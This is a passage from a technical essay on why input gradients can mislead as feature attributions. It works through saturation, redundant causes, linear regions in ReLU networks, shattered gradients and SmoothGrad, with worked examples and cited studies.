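|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
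| 2 | 0.881 | 0.315 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0074 | 0.0025 |

At a score of 6, both gradients are about a hundred times smaller than at a score of 0, but the gradient for x₁ is still three times the gradient for x₂. The model adds up the features before applying a non-linear function to the total, so saturation multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same number and doesn't change how the features rank.

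Saturation makes a feature seem to matter less whenever the model is confident, which spoils comparisons between cases. The simple fix is to explain the logit, whose gradient is (3, 1) for every case. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends this even for DeepLIFT, which measures differences from a reference input instead of gradients. In the paper's example, the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, but the two features share the increase, so x₁ gets only 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

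Switching to the logit is not enough to solve the problem in a deep network, which applies non-linear functions to thousands of intermediate sums before it computes any logit. Each of these functions can saturate separately. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the logits of their Inception classifier flatten too, so the softmax is not the only cause.

### When one part saturates and another doesn't

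A function with two parts is enough to reverse a ranking:

f = min(1, 5a) + 0.1b

A ReLU network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − 5a) + 0.1b. Here is what happens as a increases while b stays at 1:

| a | Output | Gradient (a, b) | Loss if a = 0 | Loss if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | (5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.19 | 1.05 | (5, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 0.21 | 1.1 | (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
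| 1 | 1.1 | (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |

At (1, 1), setting a to zero lowers the output by 1.0 and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.1, but the gradient is (0, 0.1). The gradient ranks a above b only until a reaches its full effect, and then ranks it below b. Unlike in logistic regression, rescaling the gradient can't restore the ranking, because the entry for a is zero.

Smooth functions have the same problem. If we replace min(1, 5a) with tanh(5a), which levels off gradually, the gradient at (1, 1) is about (0.0009, 0.1). Setting a to zero still lowers the output by almost 1.0, but a's gradient is about 110 times smaller than b's. This gradient technically satisfies the sensitivity axiom for a, since 0.0009 isn't zero.

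The chain rule explains how such reversals arise in larger networks. A feature usually affects the output along many paths through the hidden units. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the gradient as a sum over these paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its non-linear functions. A single saturated unit sets this product to zero for every path through it. The gradient is then the sum over the remaining paths, which may be minor.

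The paths that aren't saturated can even have the opposite effect. In min(1, 5x) − 0.1x, the first term is a strong positive path for the feature x, and the second is a weak negative one. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.9. But at x = 1 the positive path is saturated, so the gradient is −0.1, and someone reading it as a coefficient would conclude that x counted against the prediction.

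The same problem arises when measuring the importance of hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a network whose hidden unit doubles the input, y = 2x, and whose output is y capped at 1. At x = 1, y is 2, which is above the cap, so the output's gradient with respect to y is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the unit's value, a common measure of importance, gives y an importance of zero, even though the input affects the output only through y.

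### Redundant causes

In all the examples so far, somebody who distrusted the gradient could have found the important feature by removing it. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which this fails too. It computes

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

If each feature is either 0 or 1, this is a logical "or", so the output is 1 if at least one feature is present. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so both gradients are zero. Removing either feature alone lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

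Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own to produce it. If two people each pour a lethal dose of poison into the same glass, taking away either dose would not save the drinker. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that the outcome would be the same without one of the causes, even though both played a causal role. Removing one feature at a time tests whether that feature is necessary when all the others are present, and neither x₁ nor x₂ is necessary.

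The sensitivity axiom allows an attribution of zero to both features, because it applies only when the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different predictions. The input (1, 1) differs from the baseline (0, 0) in two features, and it has the same prediction as the baseline (0, 1). Completeness with the baseline (0, 0) does rule out zero for both, because the attributions must add up to 1, but both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) meet that requirement. Choosing the equal split, as integrated gradients does, requires the further principle that features with identical roles and values should get identical credit.

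Other combinations of features cause different errors. The table compares a linear function with three non-linear ones, taking zero as the value of an absent feature:

| Function and input | Gradient | Loss without x₁ | Loss without x₂ | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ at (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
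| x₁ + 0.8 ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the linear function. With min(x₁, x₂), removing either feature eliminates the whole output, so the separate losses add up to 2. The gradient for x₂ is zero because x₁ is smaller and limits the output, but removing one feature at a time does show here that x₂ is necessary.

In the last function, x₂ is a backup that does nothing while x₁ is present but supplies 0.8 when x₁ is removed, so removing x₁ lowers the output by only 0.2. The gradient arguably describes this case better, since x₁ alone produces the output at (1, 1). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundant causes and backups are common in neural networks, although they are rare in everyday life. One piece of evidence is that researchers can often delete many of a trained network's weights without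 much loss in performance. The paper concludes that methods based on ablation probably miss more components than people expect.

The obvious response is to remove features in groups. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and measured the effect on the classifier's score. The maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Redundancy would explain this, because a small square leaves nearby pixels that show much the same thing. But large squares give a coarse map, and redundant features may not be next to each other. Inception's 150,528 input numbers form about 11.3 billion pairs, so nobody can test them all, let alone the larger groups.

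### Is a zero gradient an error?

One could argue that none of these examples shows anything wrong with the gradient. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a gradient measures how much the score would change, relative to the size of the alteration, if we altered one pixel by an infinitesimal amount. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the score wouldn't change at all, so zero is the correct value.

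People in some fields want to know how much a small change in the input would change the prediction. Weather forecasters, for example, have long used adjoint models to calculate how sensitive a forecast is to small changes in the initial conditions. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), the input gradient is the same quantity for a neural network. The paper tests gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose trajectories circle around two lobes. The average gradients were small on the lobes and largest in the region between them, where a slight disturbance can send a trajectory to the other lobe. A forecaster who sees a gradient near zero can correctly conclude that small measurement errors won't matter much.

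Ancona and colleagues generalise the defence by distinguishing local attribution, which describes the effect of infinitesimal changes in a feature, from global attribution, which describes the feature's effect relative to a baseline. In a linear model, the local attribution is the feature's coefficient and the global attribution is its contribution to the output. Both can be correct, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise recommends comparing local methods only with each other, and global methods only with each other.

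Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when we blame something on a cause, such as a network's prediction on a feature, we implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Their post on Unofficial Google Data Science describes the gradient as a comparison with a baseline that is "too close" to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues also see the lack of a reference input as a limitation, because gradients don't show how the output behaves over a range of inputs.

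Whether x "decides" the prediction depends on the baseline we compare it with, so a defender of the gradient can reply that "without the cause" is not well defined until somebody chooses one. If the baseline for f is 1.5 instead of 0, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, and an attribution of zero is correct even by the critics' standards. Choosing a baseline is difficult for features like temperature, which have no natural value for absence. The objection to the gradient still holds, however, because every baseline below 1 gives a different prediction from the one at x = 2, and the gradient at x = 2 is zero whichever baseline we choose.

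Using a baseline can also produce attributions that seem wrong given the function's local behavior. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a region in which a function equals 3x₁ + x₂, so a change in x₁ has three times the effect of an equal change in x₂. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) still gives the two features different relative importance at different points in this region, because the function has other slopes along the path from the baseline.

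Suppose a lender scores applicants with min(1, 5a) + 0.1b, where a measures income and b measures savings. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 1.1. Her score is high because of her income, since without it she would have scored 0.1. But to raise her score further she would have to save more, because additional income would add nothing. The gradient, (0, 0.1), correctly shows how she could raise her score but is a bad explanation of why it is high.

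Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems too permissive once somebody has stated a question. Practitioners who debug a linear model want to know how much each feature contributed to the score. For that purpose, it is a mistake to read a zero gradient as evidence that the network didn't use the feature, even though the gradient is correct.

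## Are trained networks flat at the inputs they classify?

The saturating functions so far were all toy examples, and a network trained on real data could behave quite differently. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. Their first evidence comes from a photograph of a camera.

### The reflex camera

Inception gives this photograph a softmax probability of 0.9938 for the class "reflex camera". Sundararajan and colleagues computed the gradient of this probability, summed its absolute values over each pixel's three colour channels, and brightened the pixels with the largest totals. They expected these pixels to lie on the camera, or on something that helps identify it, such as the lens cap. Most lay to the left of the camera or above it.

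Inception might rely on the background, in which case the map reveals a fault in the model, or it might rely on the camera, in which case the gradient is misleading. To find out which, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it. If Inception had relied on those parts, the probability should have fallen, but it rose slightly, to 0.9966. They then computed the gradient for the altered image, and most of the large values were still outside the camera. Someone who trusted the first map might have collected photographs of cameras against other backgrounds to fix a problem the model didn't have.

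This is good evidence that Inception didn't need the background to recognise the camera. It doesn't show that those pixels had no effect, because a small change in a probability close to 1 can be a large change in the odds. Blacking out the area raised the probability from 0.9938 to 0.9966, which nearly doubled the odds from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1. The background apparently made "reflex camera" less likely, which the map couldn't show because it used absolute values. The gradient may therefore have picked up a real effect, but it was still a bad guide to why Inception classified the image as "reflex camera".

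### Dimming the image

To find out how common saturation is, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and multiplied every pixel by a number α between 0 (a black image) and 1 (the original). For each photograph they plotted the probability of the top class as α increased. All thirty curves flattened, even those whose final probability was well below 1, and most did so at about α = 0.2.

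The logits and the network's internal layers flattened too. For each layer, Sundararajan and colleagues compared its units' outputs for the dimmed image with those for the original. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the two was below 0.01 whenever α was above 0.6. Cosine distance is zero when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other, so above 60% brightness this layer produced almost the same pattern of outputs as at full brightness.

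The team's post on Unofficial Google Data Science describes a photograph of a fireboat that Inception classifies correctly with a probability of 0.999961. The curve again flattens after α = 0.2, and gradient times input sums to only 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The map highlights pixels below a bridge that seem unrelated to fireboats.

Thirty images and one network are a small sample. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, repeated the measurement with 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using logits. They recorded how far along the line from a baseline to the photograph the logit had completed most of its total rise:

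| Network | α at 90% of the rise | α at 99% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

A linear function would reach 90% of its rise at α = 0.9. All three networks reach that level much earlier, so they all flatten, but how early the flattening starts varies considerably between them.

Other kinds of network gave weaker evidence of flatness. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the same test to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They scaled down the numbers describing the molecule's atoms and bonds, and for 25 active molecules the predicted probability was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1.

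They also tested an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. It predicted the next word from the previous ten in 20 passages from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Here α scaled the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in the middle, and became flat near α = 1. The exception started above zero, and its target word was a placeholder for words outside the network's vocabulary.

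### Small gradients or cancelling gradients?

A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that the gradients are small. By the chain rule, the slope of the dimming curve at full brightness is

x·∇f = x₁ × (gradient for x₁) + … + xₙ × (gradient for xₙ)

which is the sum of gradient times input. The fireboat's 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore the slope of its curve at α = 1. This sum can be close to zero because every gradient is close to zero, or because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, the function 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 1 stays at 1 all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but both of its gradients have a magnitude of 5. Sarpong and Commey define saturation as a feature's partial derivative being close to zero throughout a region around the input, which a flat dimming curve can't establish.

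For the reflex camera, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average magnitude of the gradient, which was large at low α and nearly zero at high α. Magnitudes can't cancel, so the gradients did shrink. But they were gradients of a probability, which include the factor p × (1 − p). This factor is about 0.006 at p = 0.9938, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the softmax alone could make the gradients forty times smaller.

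The fireboat figure depends even more on the softmax. At p = 0.999961, p × (1 − p) is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the slope of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ by this factor gives a slope of about 1.2 for the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are about 10 for the photograph and below zero for the black image, which gets a probability near zero, so their average slope between black and full brightness is more than 10. The log-odds curve still flattens, to about an eighth of its average slope or less, but this is much less extreme than the 0.005% figure for the score.

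The softmax factor also can't explain why the maps highlight the wrong places, because it doesn't change the ranking of pixels, just as it doesn't change the ranking of features in logistic regression. In the post on Unofficial Google Data Science, the fireboat and its spout of water stand out at low α, but the region around the boat gains relative importance as α increases. Something in the network before the softmax must be changing which pixels have the largest gradients.

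The softmax isn't the cause of every small gradient either. After "the shareholders claimed more", the LSTM gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53, where p × (1 − p) is almost at its maximum. Yet the gradient scores of the four preceding words were only 0.0007, −0.0021, 0.0054 and −0.0009, the last being for "more", the obvious clue.

Miglani and colleagues provide the best evidence about image networks, because they measured the gradients of logits. In their example, the gradient's magnitude peaked where the logit rose, then fell, but stayed well above zero after the logit flattened. They divided the line from baseline to photograph at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and accumulated gradient times the change in input separately over each part. The contributions from the steep part must add up to 90% of the total rise, and those from the flat part to 10%. But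 the flat part's contributions had the larger overall magnitude, by a factor of 2.5 for Inception-v3, 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19, so they must mostly cancel when added. The flat part is longer for these networks, so its larger overall magnitude doesn't mean that individual gradients were larger there.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows the same pattern for another photograph. The slope along the line is close to zero from α = 0.3 to α = 1, but the gradient's magnitude stays high. *IG2* (2024) explains that the gradient and the line point in dissimilar directions, so moving along the line doesn't change the features the output is most sensitive to.

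These large gradients in the flat part contain some information about which pixels matter to the network's output, but less than those in the steep part. Miglani and colleagues tested this by removing pixels in order of their contributions, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. A useless ranking would give an area of zero. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for contributions from the steep part and 0.16 for those from the flat part, and the other two networks had similar ratios. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) compares the gradients visually and also rates those from the flat part as worse.

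The failure in image classifiers therefore differs somewhat from the one in the toy examples, where the important feature had a gradient of zero. In image classifiers, many features have sizeable gradients that largely offset one another, so someone debugging a prediction can't detect the problem just by checking for tiny gradients.

### Is dimming a fair test?

Most of the rise in these curves happens in very dark images. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) points out that the original image is unrecognisable close to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the training set included some dark photographs. That assumption doesn't cover a molecule with 30% of a carbon atom, but they defend using such an input on the grounds that the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers. They also speculate that scaling up the input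 successively switches on the ReLUs that contribute to the prediction, so that the gradients along the way reflect all of them.

This objection matters more for explanations that use the gradients of dark images than for the claim that the network is flat at its input. That claim depends only on the network's behavior near α = 1, and a photograph at 90% brightness is still an ordinary image.

A more serious limitation is that dimming tests only one direction in input space. People want an image classifier to ignore brightness, because a fireboat in slightly worse light is still a fireboat. A flat curve shows that the classifier does this, but it shows little about what would happen if only the pixels on the boat changed.

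A network can be accurate without having flat dimming curves. In the bias-free classifiers of Hesse and colleagues, which were almost as accurate as the originals, every logit changes linearly with α. Whether a network looks saturated on this test therefore depends partly on its architecture.

### Does training make networks flat?

Saturation was already known as a problem in training, because networks learn by using gradients to adjust their weights, and saturated units can interfere with this. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless found saturation in Inception, a network that had learned its task. They suggested that the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned those features adequately, by which time the input is far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

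Some flatness is almost unavoidable in a network's output probabilities. Training pushes the probability p of the correct class towards 1, so p × (1 − p) approaches zero. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derived that the magnitude of p's gradient is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p) if the gradients of the logits have about the same magnitude for all classes and inputs. Their measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images supported the formula.

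The same formula implies that gradients also vanish when the network gives the correct class a probability near zero. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose gradients were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. So a tiny gradient can indicate that the network is confident without indicating that it has learned the right features. This is a problem for debugging, because confident mistakes are among the predictions people most want to explain.

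Novak and colleagues also trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the magnitude of its gradients along closed curves through the space of possible images. When a curve passed through three training images of different digits, the magnitude dropped sharply near each image. It stayed about the same along random curves, which are far from any real digit. This fits the idea that training flattens the function around the training data, although these were again gradients of probabilities.

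For logits the evidence is more indirect. According to *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), the boundaries between a network's linear regions move away from the training data late in training and gather near the decision boundary. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a theory of this late change, in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, limits how densely the regions can be packed. The timing is consistent with the hypothesis, but having few boundaries nearby makes the gradient stable, not necessarily small. For example, the linear model 3a + 0.02b has no boundaries, yet it isn't flat anywhere.

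*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) compared each image's input gradients at different stages of training. In the first three passes through the data, the network tended to classify the images whose gradients varied most correctly. In the last three passes, the images whose gradients varied most had the highest error rates. This suggests that gradients settle earlier for easy images, as one would expect if they stop changing once the network has learned the relevant features. However, a gradient can settle at a large value, so this doesn't show that the network is flat at those images. The direct test of flatness would be to track the logit gradients of features known to be important throughout training, which none of these studies does.

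Research on transformers uses "saturation" in a different sense. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), a saturated network is the limit that a network approaches as all its weights grow indefinitely. In this limit, attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others, makes sharp selections instead of graded ones. The paper found that the overall magnitude of the weights in the language model T5 grew with the square root of training time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) summarises a comparison in which the internal representations of pretrained transformers were very similar to those of their saturated versions, while randomly initialised transformers showed no such similarity.

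This also points to training as the cause, but some smaller transformers reached full saturation early in training. Sharp attention also doesn't make the whole output flat, because small changes to a word can still affect the output through the content of the selected words, even if they no longer affect which words the network selects.

### An LSTM with adjustable saturation

In all of these networks, researchers have to infer which features mattered. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand. One of them reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and answers "true" if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other letters between the two.

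The LSTM solves this task by counting. Each relevant letter adds tanh(u) to a counter, where u is a number that Hao can choose. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a larger u means more saturation, but the network's answers are the same for every u in the test. For the string "accb", the correct answer is "true" because the a comes before the b:

| u | Amount added, tanh(u) | Slope of tanh at u | Score for "true" |
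|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.64 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 | 0.642 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.0013 | 0.761 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.0000005 | 0.762 |

As u increased, the gradient-based scores for the letter a fell and those for b rose, even though the answer depends on both. At u = 8, gradient times input was zero for every letter, but the network's score for "true" had barely changed since u = 4, and the network was still counting the same letters in the same way.

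Saturation alone can therefore erase an attribution without changing the network's strategy. Dimming can't explain this result, because the test computes the gradient at the original string. But Hao chose the value of u, and the experiment provides no evidence that training would produce a value as high as 8. Hao used 0.7 for the other tests on this task.

Another hand-built LSTM predicts which closing bracket must come next. After "[([]", for example, it predicts ")". It keeps a list of the open brackets and multiplies the input to one crucial tanh by a very large constant, which makes the tanh almost completely flat. The network solves the task perfectly, but its gradient is zero for every bracket it reads.

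## Why do nearly identical inputs get different gradients?

In a flat region the gradient is too small. It can also be far too large, or have the wrong sign, when the slope changes over distances too short to matter. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so a graph of f looks like a straight line with slope 1. Between x = 0 and x = 1, f rises by about 1.008. But its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between −9 and 11, and changing x by about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other.

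At x = 0 the gradient is 11. Here is what it predicts for steps of different sizes:

| Increase in x | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0094 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.008 |

If the gradient of 11 is used as a coefficient, it gives the right change in output for a step of 0.0001 in x, but a change 24 times too large for a step of 0.01. The gradient is negative at about 47% of inputs, even though raising x by 0.1 always raises the output.

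Gradients can also rank features in the wrong order. For example, if the output is f(x) + 2b, a unit change in b has about twice the effect of a unit change in x, but the gradient for x is larger in magnitude than the gradient for b at about 87% of inputs.

Nearly identical inputs can get different gradients because differentiation multiplies the height of each wave in a function by its frequency. The sine term has a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1000, so it adds a wave of height 10 to the derivative. A component that barely affects the output can therefore dominate the gradient.

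### Crossing from one region to the next

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient gives the exact coefficients. They change when the input crosses a boundary, where some unit switches on or off. The output doesn't jump there, because the unit's own output is zero when it switches. In the earlier example, 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), moving from (2.99, 0) to (3.01, 0) changes the output from 5.98 to 6.01, but the gradient changes from (2, −2) to (1, −3).

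The size of the jump is the switching unit's gradient, here (1, 1), times its effect on the output, here −1.

ReLU networks can zigzag as fast as the sine does. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a known construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. But small random errors in the weights and biases destroyed most of the sawtooth, which made them doubt that ordinary networks come anywhere near the maximum number of linear regions.

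### How many regions do networks have?

Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units, although it could in principle grow exponentially. They then trained small networks on the MNIST digits, to accuracies of 95–98%, and counted the regions along lines through the all-zero image and a training image. The count stayed close to the number of units, falling slightly early in training and then rising again.

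They also measured how far 10,000 random inputs were from the nearest boundary. For a unit whose input is z(x) and whose threshold is b, this distance is approximately

|z(x) − b| / (magnitude of the gradient of z)

and the smallest value over all units gives the distance for the whole network. It was roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, and real training or test images gave similar results.

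In a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The theory predicts about half the square of the number of units, or 4,608 regions for a network with 96 units. They tried to increase the number of regions by training such a network to memorise random labels for random points, but even after 2,000 passes through the data the number had grown only by a small factor.

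There are "surprisingly few" of these regions compared with the theoretical maximum, but they are still very small for someone reading gradients as coefficients. In a network with 192 units, the nearest boundary would be about 0.002 to 0.008 away from an input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, changing one pixel by half a step to two steps moves the input that far.

The number of regions doesn't determine how much the gradient varies. Crossing one boundary switches one unit out of hundreds on or off, and the coefficients on the two sides may be almost the same. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the coefficients nearly always differ, but they don't prove that the difference is large.

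Both papers are from 2019 and use small, fully connected networks. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) searched the regions around 1,000 test points and found that one region can contain several classes. Hanin and Rolnick had thought that two inputs in the same region were unlikely to get different classes. The 2020 paper also reports evidence that batch normalisation makes regions smaller.

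Gradients seem to become more stable with longer training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* observed that boundaries move away from the training data late in training. The MNIST counts covered only 20 passes through the data, which may have been too few to show this. The shift tended to be sharper in deeper networks and came sooner with more training data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* repeated similar experiments and proved that the density of boundaries near the data limits how much the output can vary there. So the gradient at a training image may be more stable than the MNIST counts suggest, at least in a network trained well past the point of fitting its data.

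### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how much the coefficients change in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted from each input to the next like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

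They explain this using the fact that a gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all active. If half the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs, and a quarter are active for both, then only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. The fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other therefore halves with each layer, so in a network with L layers the two gradients have a correlation of 1/2ᴸ.

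A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, which gives every path a way around the ReLUs. In networks with skip connections, called residual networks or ResNets, the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ:

| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Skip connections alone therefore don't keep gradients correlated in very deep networks. With batch normalisation added, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Scaling down each layer's contribution helps further. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling and 0.7 if each layer's contribution is multiplied by 0.1.

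The formulas apply to what Balduzzi and colleagues call typical pairs of inputs, which share half of their active units. Two nearly identical photographs would share far more. The evidence about neighbouring inputs comes from the one-dimensional plots, and all of the analysis concerns networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. Their result is a good reason to suspect that depth and architecture affect the stability of gradients, but it can't show how stable a trained classifier's gradients are.

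In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph by adding a random pattern too faint for a person to notice. They then moved gradually from the original to the altered version and computed a trained network's gradient along the way. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. The network behaved like the sine example, although the plot shows only one pixel in one photograph.

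### Averaging the gradient

If the gradient at a single point is unreliable, an obvious repair is to average it over a neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, makes n copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and averages the n gradients:

average gradient = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise)

For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) we can calculate the result exactly. If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging over infinitely many copies multiplies the wave in the derivative by e^(−(1000σ)²/2):

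| σ | Range of the average slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 to 7.07 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 to 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

Noise of 0.003 is enough to recover a slope close to 1 at every input, but only by averaging the slopes of many noisy copies of the input. The individual slopes still vary between −9 and 11, so an average of 50 would typically be off by about 1, as large as the slope itself. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

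For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the best results, though the ideal level varied from image to image. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad's maps consistently looked more coherent than those of raw gradients or integrated gradients, especially when the object had a plain background.

This evidence is entirely visual, unlike later tests that delete the highlighted pixels and retrain the network. A map that looks better to a person may not explain the model any better. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, and that noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

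### Which function does the average describe?

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. In the sine example with σ = 0.003, this function is about x + 0.0001 sin(1000x), which is almost a straight line.

SmoothGrad's values are also the coefficients of a linear regression. Suppose someone samples many noisy copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model by least squares. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that with enough samples the fitted coefficients equal SmoothGrad's values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) and *GLIME* (2023) derive the same result in other ways, and *GLIME* adds that the coefficients approach the raw gradient as the noise shrinks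 to zero.

SmoothGrad is therefore a natural extension of the analogy with linear models. It gives the best linear model over a neighbourhood, while the raw gradient gives the best one at a point. Unlike the raw gradient, SmoothGrad requires someone to choose the neighbourhood, and Sarpong and Commey list this choice among the assumptions that studies should report.

The neighbourhoods that work for images are also much larger than they look. Noise of 10% on each of MNIST's 784 pixels moves the image a distance of about 2.8, over 350 times the distance to the nearest boundary between linear regions in a network with 192 units. The average therefore covers a huge number of these regions, and the coefficients don't describe any single one.

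Some of the copies aren't valid images. If a pixel is completely white, half of its noisy values will be brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such out-of-range samples, and estimates that their share is as high as 12.62%.

Averaging also doesn't solve saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is zero at every point above 1, so the average is zero unless some noisy copies land below 1. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise with σ equal to 10% of the range (0.2) gives an average slope of about 0.0000003, and 20% gives about 0.006. Larger noise would give x more credit, but the method would then be measuring how the function behaves far from x = 2 rather than correcting for small fluctuations.

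### Is the noise part of the function?

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in gradient maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives, but allowed that scattered pixels might matter to the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the speckle reflects the function the network has learned. If that function contains sharp changes, its gradient maps will contain fine detail, and smoothing them hides a real property of the model.

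To test this, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in how sharply their units switch on. They replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

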